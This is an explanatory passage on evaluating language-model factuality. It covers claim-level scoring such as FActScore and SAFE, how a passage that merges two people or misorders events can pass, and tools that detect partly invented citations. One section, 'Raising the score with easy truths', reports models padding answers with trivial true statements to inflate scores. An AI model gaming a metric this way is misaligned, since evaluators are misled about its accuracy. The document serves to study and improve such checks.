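One improvement is to distinguish a slightly different title from a completely different one. Suppose 4.9% of correct citations have a small difference in the title, such as a missing subtitle, and only 0.1% have a completely different title. A completely different title would then subtract about 10 bits instead of 4.32. The total would still be +8.9 with the weights for clerical errors, but −5.8 with the weights for a model's guesses.

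Another option is blocking, which rejects any pair that disagrees on a chosen field. Fellegi's ideal field for blocking has very few errors and many possible values, so a disagreement is strong evidence against a match. A title has many possible values, but the rule would have to allow for missing subtitles and typing errors.

Programs that repair reference lists can reasonably accept less exact matches. One procedure that Guenci and colleagues describe searches by identifier and year first, then by combinations such as year, first author and page number, and by title similarity only as a last resort. Each field that agrees adds to a score, and the program accepts the match if the score is high enough. This works when the cited article exists and the aim is to find it despite errors in the reference.

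Someone checking a language model's citation also needs to know what those errors are. A high total may identify the article that the citation most resembles, but the citation's title could still be wrong. The checker can use the total to choose a record, then list every field in the citation that conflicts with that record.

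## How can every claim check out while the passage is false?

Decompose-then-verify, the usual way of scoring a long answer from a language model, involves looking up each atomic claim separately and counting how many pass. It doesn't include the first step of record linkage, which is to check whether several details belong to one person or work. A passage can therefore be false as a whole even though every claim in it passes.

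### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known score of this kind, FActScore, in 2023. For an answer with *n* claims, of which the chosen source supports *s*:

FActScore = *s*/*n*

A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers, so declining a question costs it nothing.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into claims, annotators corrected the split, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. Because this work cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version, in which a model checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. It estimated the systems' scores with an error of less than 2%.

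Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Chiang and Lee point out a fourth, that a passage is true if all its claims are true.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query and collects the results, repeating this five times by default, then decides whether the results support the claim.

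The wider search avoids some false alarms. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, so it counted this claim as unsupported even though the fact appears on the film's page.

Wei and colleagues also changed the formula, so that a model can't score well by saying very little. They set a target number of supported claims, *K*, and combine precision (*s*/*n*) with a form of recall:

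recall = *s*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If *K* is 64, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has 100% precision but only 16% recall, so its F1@64 is 27%. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0%. Neither the wider search nor the new formula tests whether the supported claims belong together.

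### One life made from two

Chiang and Lee asked a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach of the same name. A reader would conclude that one man died at about 34. Every claim in the biography is true of one of the two men, so its FActScore is 100%.

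A passage can be false even when each claim is true of someone, because it can combine facts about different people as if they were one person. The same error occurs in a mixed credit file, where each debt is real but some belong to another person. Citations don't expose the error, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee's remedy is a score called D-FActScore. A model splits the biography into claims as before, then groups them by the person they seem to describe, using only the wording, as a reader with no other knowledge of the subject would. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, a step called entity linking, and checks the group's claims against that page alone. The score is still the share of supported claims, but a claim that is true only of someone else now fails.

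If the Hanley biography contained ten claims, six true of the swimmer and four true only of the coach, its score would fall from 100% to 60%. The score of the biography that combined facts about three men called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%.

The grouping step avoids penalizing answers that properly describe several people. One model wrote a paragraph about two men called Joseph F. Smith and clearly separated the church president born in 1838 from the Pennsylvania politician born in 1920. The claims therefore form two groups, each with its own page, and the paragraph scores 87% under both methods.

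Chiang and Lee measured how often models merge people by giving each model the five best-matching Wikipedia passages for each of the 500 ambiguous names on their list. Annotators and an automatic version of the method both scored 300 of the resulting biographies, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore, annotators | D-FActScore, annotators | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
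|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

In the annotators' scoring, the two open models lost 16.4 and 8.7 points when all the claims in a group had to fit one person, while ChatGPT lost 6.2. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences directly from the passages but was worse at keeping different people separate. On average, Llama's paragraphs drew on 1.7 people but almost always read as one biography, while ChatGPT's covered 2.3 people and read as 2.2 biographies.

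The automatic version found only about half of Llama's drop. All the scores for the full set of 500 names came from this version, so the real drops were probably larger than the measured ones. Those ranged from 1.5 points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for the same Llama model, which has 13 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost nearly as much, 8.4 points.

All these models date from 2023, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. ChatGPT's results suggest that better models merge different people into one less often, but they don't show how often current models do it.

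D-FActScore also depends on a source, such as Wikipedia, that has already sorted its facts by person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with no Wikipedia page. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of papers under the student's name, and would first have to decide which of them describe the same person. An error in this step, known as record linkage, would carry over into the score.

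It may be easier to settle the person's identity before writing anything. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects an expert's public work and turns it into instructions for AI agents. Before gathering sources, the tool runs a web search and uses a model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops and prompts for a more specific name. This prevents the tool from silently combining two people who share a name, such as an economist and a basketball coach.

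### True events in a false order

A passage about one person or subject can still connect true claims falsely. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct and both concern Japan, so linking them to the right entities wouldn't reveal the error. The error is the word "because", which D-FActScore doesn't check.

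Zheng and colleagues built a test set called MontageLie to measure how well evaluators catch a related error, in which a story's events are presented in the wrong order. They took 1,303 long texts, about half television series transcripts and half literary works, each with a summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting each event as the next thing that happened.

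The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them, or 10%. The easiest rearrangements reverse 80% to 90% of pairs, and the hardest reverse 5% to 15%. Annotators checked 200 of the new summaries, 50 at each level. They found the individual events intact in at least 98% of the summaries at every level, and the overall meaning changed in at least 96%.

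The table gives each method's AUC, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average AUC | AUC on the smallest rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.45% | 49.65% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.63% | 56.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B reading the whole summary | 58.71% | 54.44% |
| Qwen3-32B reading the whole summary | 63.49% | 59.24% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 64.23% | 58.57% |
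| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 65.25% | 57.87% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary than when it checked claims one by one for FActScore, so splitting the text removed information the model could have used.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep claim-level checking but add the missing comparison. A model sorts the claims into events, such as a resignation, and descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. It checks each claim against the source, then arranges the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives. The final score is:

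DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

DoveScore is α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*, where *E* and *D* are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that are correct, α is the share of claims that are event claims, and *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a summary has eight event claims and two descriptive claims, all correct, but 30% of the event pairs are reversed. Its FActScore is 100%, but its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%.

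The new score was nearly 15 points better than FActScore, but only about one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini to read the whole summary. On the smallest rearrangements, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Its main advantage over a single reading is that the two lists show which events have moved. Comparing order also wouldn't catch the sentence about Tokyo, or any story that tells events in the right order but gives a false reason for them.

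### Do newer models notice the false part?

The evaluators in the MontageLie test, including GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The result for FActScore follows from the method, because a stronger model would still find that each event took place. The 64% result from reading the whole summary is more likely to be out of date.

The closest recent evidence comes from *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which tested scientific claims whose most obvious part is true but which are false in some less obvious way. In an invented example, a trial report says that blood pressure fell by 12 points in younger patients and 8 in older ones. The claim "blood pressure fell in both groups, with the larger fall among older patients" begins with a statement the report supports, but a checker has to compare the two numbers to see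 that the rest is false.

They compared these claims with ordinary false claims, which contain one obvious error such as a changed number. The table shows the results for claims about clinical trial reports.

| Model | True claims accepted | Obvious errors rejected | Less obvious errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |

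All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the less obvious errors in trial reports, tables and charts. Some differences were small, such as GPT-5.4's 2-point drop on tables, which is within the margin of error. Gemini's rejection rate on charts fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. Claude's rate fell less, but it also accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, so part of its success came from rejecting claims in general.

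The researchers then gave the models a list of the separate facts relevant to the claim, which made no consistent difference. Telling the models how those facts fitted together did help, and when they also received the final conclusion, they caught nearly all the errors in claims about trial reports and tables. The models' difficulty was therefore in combining the facts, a step that claim-by-claim checking omits.

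Liu, Rao and colleagues also told Gemini to list the parts of each claim and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. Gemini then rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. The instruction made Gemini stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

These were single sentences that GPT-5-mini had designed to mislead, so the results don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary answers or get past a check of a whole passage. They do suggest that stronger models reduce the problem without removing it.

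### Checking the relations as well as the claims

A more direct remedy is to check each relation as its own claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the relations in a sentence, including cause, time, comparison and negation, before splitting it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead uses a model to restore any relations of time, cause or comparison that the split left out. Either method should turn the sentence about Tokyo into three claims, and the claim that the city's population depends on the height of Mount Fuji would fail the check.

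This works only when the text states the relation, which a rearranged story may leave to the reader.

Another approach is to check groups of claims together. *CLATTER* (2025) has a model check each small claim against a document and then check combinations of them. There are too many combinations to check them all, since even 30 claims form 435 pairs. The instructions also end by telling the model to accept the text if the document supports all its components, so it's unclear what the model should do when every component passes but a combination fails.

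Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, use probability to combine conflicting evidence. Their system retrieves passages for each claim, and a language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. A graphical model, which represents how the truth of one statement affects the probability of others, then combines these estimates. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and each passage from a reliable source starts with 99%.

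In one example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both passages were certainly reliable, the weight for "true" would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the claim would be 31% likely to be true. Allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 32%. When the system finds a third passage that contradicts the second, the second counts for less, and the claim's probability rises to 59%.

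Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, FactReasoner's estimate of the share of supported claims was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for FActScore. Nearly all the gain came from comparing each claim with every passage in the collection, including those retrieved for other claims. Modelling the relations between passages produced no measurable improvement, because most related passages agreed with each other.

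Comparing every claim with every passage takes far more prompts than FActScore, which uses about one per claim. A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each could have up to 93 different passages, which would require as many as 2,883 prompts.

FactReasoner also has no direct links between the claims in the answer, so it can't represent that "born in 1936" and "died in 1970" are supposed to describe one man. It might detect a problem if the swimmer's page contradicted the coach's date of death, but it would treat this as two sources disagreeing about one person. A rearranged story would also pass, because the source supports every event in it.

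### Making a claim stand alone

A claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can look it up separately. In a simple example from *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the system replaces "He" with his name.

Models usually extract claims from a passage accurately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, and another 13 needed more context to be understood.

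A name may not be enough to identify someone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the extracted claim says only "Ann Jansson", a checker may find a page about an athlete of the same name and accept the claim. If the claim says "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", that page doesn't support it. Similarly, a checker would accept "Dick Hanley died in 1970" but reject "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970".

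Adding too much detail can instead make a true claim fail. If the claim also gave Jansson's birthday and club, a page that confirmed the medal but left out the birthday wouldn't fully support it. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding just enough to identify the subject and choosing the wording that the most documents would support. For example, "rugby player" is a better description than the name of a player's former team.

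Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from adding too much context to a claim, using evidence they wrote for the purpose. In one case, the claim "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". The evidence confirmed the date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation, so the rewritten claim failed. Rewriting with a simple prompt changed 13.4% of all claims from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for SAFE's more restrictive prompt. After reviewing these cases by hand, they estimate that about 6% of claims have a real problem of this kind, averaged over the two prompts. If the errors were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have at least one about 60% of the time.

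*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this choice by attaching context to a claim but marking it separately. The paper's example is the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments. An older method splits off the population figure and loses its date. Another keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim fail. TriQua stores the population as the main fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three and the system identifies the year as the error.

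Partial credit makes sense for a population figure but can be too generous for other claims. In the medical example, changing "patients with head injuries" to "patients without head injuries" makes the advice wrong for every patient it mentions, so the rest of the claim deserves little credit.

In a test on 157 biographies using a large 2026 model, TriQua's scores differed from the annotators' by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for the two older methods. The annotators' scores in this test were the percentages of claims that were supported, so a method could match them perfectly and still give the Hanley biography 100%.

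### Raising the score with easy truths

A model can raise its share of supported claims without removing any errors. A biography with ten claims, five of them false, scores 50%. If the model adds 15 statements such as "she is a person" and "she is known for her work", 20 of the 25 claims are true and the score rises to 80%, although all five errors remain.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *CORE* that this works in practice. They prompted a model to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It replied that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. They found that models trained to write like this could easily score over 80% while conveying almost no knowledge.

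F1@K makes padding more attractive. The answer with ten supported claims scored 27% when *K* was 64, and adding 54 trivial true claims would raise its score to 100%. Merging two people can also raise the score, because the model can then draw supported claims from both lives.

The score can also depend on how finely the text is split into claims. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, found that people and models disagreed widely about how finely to split German administrative documents, even with detailed guidelines. "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. Gunjal and Durrett cite a study in which two methods extracted an average of 20.2 and 32.9 claims from the same kind of biography. If one claim is false, a passage scores 95% when split into 20 claims and 97% when split into 33.

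Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to select the claims before checking them. Their program drops any claim that follows from another selected claim, and gives each of the others a weight that depends on how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements that hold for nearly any subject, such as that the person exists or is famous. Using natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given those facts gets a weight of 0.01, while one that is 0.1% likely gets 6.9. The program then picks the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight. Statements like "Rami is a football player" lose most of their influence, and repeating them adds nothing.

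The selection sometimes keeps a sentence whole when splitting it would hide an error. "The coin lands heads and tails" is impossible, but its two halves would together score 50%, because one of them must be true. The program keeps the combined claim, which scores zero. This doesn't help with the two Hanleys, because a birth date and a death date are both informative and neither follows from the other.

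### The case for checking claims

Defenders of claim-level checking usually say that it is cheap and shows where the errors are. Zhao and colleagues compared three methods on 786 claims from biographies, judging them against annotators who could search the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the annotators on 70% of claims, cost about 2 cents per answer and took about 40 seconds. SAFE agreed on 84%, but cost 49 cents and took nearly 29 minutes. Their own method, which searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89%, cost 7 cents and took 7 minutes. All three cost far less than the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for human work on each biography.

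A model can read the whole passage with one prompt, so the computation required is a weak argument against doing so. In the MontageLie test, that prompt also worked much better than FActScore.

The better argument for checking claims separately is that it helps locate errors. Models are much better at detecting that a text contains an error than at finding the wrong words, and a list of failed claims shows the user where to look. *FactCorrector* uses such a list to repair answers. FactReasoner identifies the false claims and the passages that contradict them, and a second model uses that information to rewrite the answer. In one example, the share of supported claims rose from 42% to 93%. But FactReasoner also scored the corrected answers, so if it marks a false combination of true claims as supported at the start, the final score won't reflect the error either.

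A failed claim is more informative than a perfect score. If the evidence contradicts a date, the user knows what to fix, but a passage whose claims all pass may still merge two people into one or reverse cause and effect. The survey *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth, and it reports mixed evidence on whether splitting improves verification.

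A checker could keep the advantages of claim-level checking and cover some of its gaps by working in a different order. It would first identify which person or thing each part of the answer describes, then check all the claims in that part against a single record, and finally check whether the passage as a whole gets the order and causes of events right. For a biography with about 30 claims, this would add only a few prompts to the 30 or so that FActScore already needs. None of these studies tested the full sequence, and the last step would still depend on how well the model combines facts.

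## How are references that mix real and invented details detected?

References are the best-measured case of partial fabrication because databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex list the titles, authors, venues and years of millions of academic works. A checker can find the cited work's record and compare every detail with it. Claim-by-claim scoring of biographies leaves out this step.

A hybrid reference may have real authors and a false title. Ansari describes one that credits nine power engineers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", published in 2020. The nine did write a paper together that year, but its title, volume and page numbers are different. A reviewer who recognised the names might not check the other details.

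Other references have a real title and false authors. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined papers on computing education and found a reference to "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The title, conference and identifier are correct, but the three prominent researchers listed as its authors did not write the paper. Searching for the title or following the link leads to the right paper, so only comparing the author lists reveals the error.

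A valid identifier can also lead to the wrong paper. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" by Chen Zhu and others. The preprint number in the reference leads to a paper that compares traditional web search with search by language models.

Tong and colleagues show that a working link proves little about a reference. In their study of false references, preprint numbers were valid about equally often whether or not the reference could be traced to a real work. Among the traceable references, 73 of 84 numbers were valid, and 72 of those 73 opened a paper with the cited title. Among the untraceable ones, 35 of 39 numbers were valid, but none opened a paper with the cited title.

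### How common are mixtures?

Studies disagree about how often a false reference contains something real.

| References from | Number | Mixed, or traceable to a real work | Wholly invented, or untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 papers | 100 | 31% | 66% |
| Computing education papers | 30 | 57% | 43% |
| CiteResolve, a test set | 423 | 60% | 40% |

The NeurIPS figures come from Ansari, who classified 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications, 27 as partial corruptions and 4 as having "hijacked" identifiers, which open an unrelated paper. Two of the other three were unfilled templates, including one by "Firstname Lastname", and Ansari classified the third by its plausible but nonexistent title. Ansari also gave every reference a secondary category, and another 29 had mismatched identifiers listed there. Ansari presents it as a critical finding that all 100 references combined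 two kinds of failure, but that result is hard to avoid when every reference is given a secondary category.

Ansari sorted the references alone, so we can't tell whether another person would have sorted them the same way. The list came from GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations. Its staff had checked each reference the tool flagged.

Tong and colleagues built CiteResolve from 423 false references in an earlier test set that Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *CiteAudit*. Two annotators independently judged whether each reference pointed to one real work, and they agreed on 415 of them. They traced 252 references to a real work, and in 185 of these only the listed authors were wrong.

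Differences in definition don't explain why CiteResolve has so many more traceable references. Ansari counts a reference with real authors and a false title as a mixture, while Tong and colleagues usually count it as untraceable, because the same people may have written many papers. Applying Tong and colleagues' rule to the NeurIPS references would widen the gap. The rule does help explain why most of the traceable references have a correct title, since a nearly exact title is the main evidence the annotators accepted.

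How each study collected its references probably matters more. GPTZero's tool flags references that it can't verify in a search, so it may miss a real title with false authors, which is easy to find. Shi and colleagues compared every field with a record, so they were more likely to notice a wrong author. They also counted a reference as false if it had any substantive error, whether a person or a model made it.

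Some of the 185 author errors may be ordinary mistakes. Denny and colleagues found 225 author errors in references to real papers, and by far the most common was leaving out an author, which people did long before chatbots. They counted a reference as a hallucination only if it contained verifiably false information and repeated searches failed to find a valid record. Only 30 references met both conditions. All 17 hybrids included invented author names, and 7 also included at least one correct name.

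A short author list can also suggest that a reference is invented, before anyone looks it up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references that ten models wrote on request, and found that the invented ones listed fewer authors. A classifier that used only the text of each reference had an AUC of 83% on references from models left out of its training. This could help a reviewer decide which references to check first, but many real papers have one or two authors.

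Models with web search still make these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. The models got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the entries fully correct. If errors were independent across the eight or nine fields in each entry, only 20% to 25% of entries would have been fully correct, so the errors must cluster in certain entries. Some of these had the wrong title, authors and venue because the model had substituted a different work, while others had a single wrong field.

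Field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests the models still relied heavily on memory. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their entries using records from a register, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

### How many papers contain invented references?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works are missing from every index, so they did not treat each failed search as an invented reference. Instead, they measured how much the rate of failed searches rose after ChatGPT appeared. For example, if 1% of searches failed before and 1.4% afterwards, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models.

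By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three sites where researchers post papers before peer review. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more failed searches (correlation 0.44), as we would expect if language models were a major cause. Changes in what people cite could account for some of the increase.

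The estimate covers only titles that don't exist, so it leaves out every reference that has a real title but false authors. In CiteResolve, at least 200 of the 423 false references have the right title and would pass a check of titles alone. The number of partly invented references could therefore be much higher than the estimate, though the share in CiteResolve may not hold elsewhere.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of untraceable references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by 0.1 points. Ansari found a similar pattern at NeurIPS, where 49 of the 53 affected papers had one or two invented references.

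Real researchers named in invented references tend to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that they had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits the argument that a famous name is easy to guess and should therefore have a low match weight.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Part of the earlier period predates ChatGPT, so people or older software must have produced some of the invalid references.

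Xu and colleagues also checked only titles. They accepted a reference if its title was more than 90% similar to a recorded one, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Only 0.4% of references from real papers fell at or below that threshold, compared with 50.3% of references that models had written for a separate test.

Smaller fields show the same increase. Denny and colleagues found 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, affecting 2.3% of papers. They also cite Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, who found 20 affected papers at language technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. We can't compare these figures directly because some studies count references and others count papers, and they use different standards of proof.

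### From a printed reference to a verdict

Two systems from 2026, CiteAnchor (Tong and colleagues) and CiteTracer (Li, Lin and Ma, *Source or It Didn't Happen*), compare a reference's other fields as well as its title. Both extract the fields, search for records, compare the fields with those records and return a verdict.

In one of CiteAnchor's test cases, a reference lists ten authors for "Atom3d: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions". The paper is real and has 13 authors, but seven of the ten listed names are not among them.

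Extraction separates a reference into its title, authors, venue, year and identifier. An error at this stage can make a correct reference look false. CiteTracer uses one model to find and transcribe each reference in a PDF, and another to compare the transcription with an image of the page. In a test of this step, a parser with fixed rules extracted 85.6% of author fields correctly, and a language model raised this to 98.2%. The model is also instructed to keep "et al.", so that a shortened author list isn't mistaken for one with names missing.

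Both systems then start with the sources that take the least work to search. CiteTracer checks its stored records first, then opens any links in the reference, queries eight academic databases and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the reference, and it doesn't reject a reference missing from one database until it has tried the others.

A wrong detail can also keep a search from finding the right work. If a search by title and author finds nothing plausible, CiteAnchor searches for the title alone or a shortened version of it. In one test, it did this for 350 of the 3,356 references. The Atom3d paper, for example, would be hard to find by searching for the seven false names but easy to find by its title.

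Next, the systems compare each field with the record and label it a match, a conflict or missing. They ignore differences in capitalisation and accept initials and common abbreviations. CiteAnchor compares titles with two measures:

overlap = shared words ÷ words in the longer title

containment = shared words ÷ words in the shorter title

If a reference gives "Sleep and memory" and the record gives "Sleep and memory in older adults", the overlap is 50% but the containment is 100%. The high containment suggests that someone left out part of the title.

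A detector should treat a detail that is missing from databases differently from one that they contradict. If a reference gives volume 35 for a conference paper and no database lists a volume, CiteTracer marks the reference as "potential", meaning that a person should check it. If a database lists volume 34 instead, CiteTracer marks the reference as hallucinated. It also uses "potential" for plausible variants of a name, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", and for sources that academic databases don't cover, such as blog posts.

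The database record may also be wrong, especially if the database copies its data from elsewhere. CiteAnchor therefore looks for a more reliable record before treating a difference in authors as a conflict. If the reference names extra authors, CiteAnchor requires two independent records that omit them.

### One record for every field

CiteTracer accepts a reference automatically only if a single record matches every field the reference contains. A weaker rule would accept a reference whose fields match different records, which is the mistake that let the biography of three John Hemmings pass. The "Programming Is Hard" reference would pass the weaker rule because its title is in one record and each of its three listed authors is in others. It fails the stricter rule because no single record has both that title and those authors.

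An average score can hide the same problem. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave each reference a score based on its similarity to the closest record:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as real. If half the authors are false and everything else is correct, the reference scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90 and passes. If none of the authors are correct, it scores 0.80, which falls in a middle category called "unresolved". The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but could not settle the other 15.

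Shi and colleagues multiply the results instead. Their CiteAudit system gives each field a 1 if it matches the record and a 0 if it conflicts, so a single conflict reduces the product to 0. This prevents a correct title from making up for false authors, but too strict a definition of a match would reject many correct references, since a paper may appear online in one year and in a journal the next. CiteAudit and CiteAnchor both make some allowance for such differences.

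CiteAudit accepts a reference without comparing its fields if it is similar enough to one already verified, which could undermine the system's strict rule. It measures similarity with embeddings, which Sinha found poor at separating a true statement from a plausible false one. A copy of a verified reference with one author changed might therefore pass.

When fixed rules can't settle a case, the systems send it to a language model. In one test of CiteAnchor, rules settled 80% of the references. A model judged each remaining comparison three times, and CiteAnchor used the majority answer. CiteTracer has three judges with separate instructions for correct, uncertain and hallucinated references, and it sends each unsettled case to the judge that fits the case's pattern of matches and conflicts.

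### Which work did the reference mean?

CiteAnchor determines separately whether a reference is wrong and which work it refers to. The Atom3d reference is wrong because its listed authors don't match the record, but its title still identifies the paper, so CiteAnchor can return the correct entry. The Chen Zhu reference has a title that matches no record and a preprint number that belongs to another paper, so CiteAnchor labels the reference false and suggests no replacement.

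CiteAnchor returns a source only if the evidence supports exactly one. Suggesting the closest real paper instead would be risky, because an author might cite it without having read it.

On CiteResolve, a system succeeds if it flags the reference and then either finds the right source or correctly suggests none. CiteAnchor succeeded on 74.7% of the references, while the same model with ordinary web search succeeded on 58.4%. Most of the difference came from references with no identifiable source. CiteAnchor succeeded on 92.4% of these, compared with 31.0% for web search.

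For references that had an identifiable source, CiteAnchor flagged the error and proposed a source in only 65.9% of cases, while web search did so in 85.3%. When CiteAnchor proposed a source, the source was correct 95.2% of the time. CiteAnchor may have flagged some of the remaining references without proposing a source. Still, the result suggests that a checker can have more trouble with a reference that mixes real and invented details than with one that matches no real source, because the real details make the mixed reference easier to accept.

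### Hits and false alarms

Shi and colleagues collected 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from real papers. Several checkers have since run on this set.

| Checker | False references caught | Correct references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 21% |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 75% |
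| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 (77%) | 120 (4%) | 75% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (81%) | 54 (2%) | 88% |

GPTZero raised four false alarms for every false reference it caught, whereas CiteAnchor caught seven false references for every false alarm. GPTZero's false alarms show why people needed to check the references in the list that Ansari used. Because people did check them, the false alarms don't discredit that list.

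CiteAnchor was more accurate than CiteAudit when both used the same model. CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same F1 as CiteAnchor (83.8% against 84.1%), but it caught 66 more false references and raised 95 more false alarms. An author checking a draft might prefer CiteAudit, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, but a conference that rejects papers over false references would have more reason to choose CiteAnchor.

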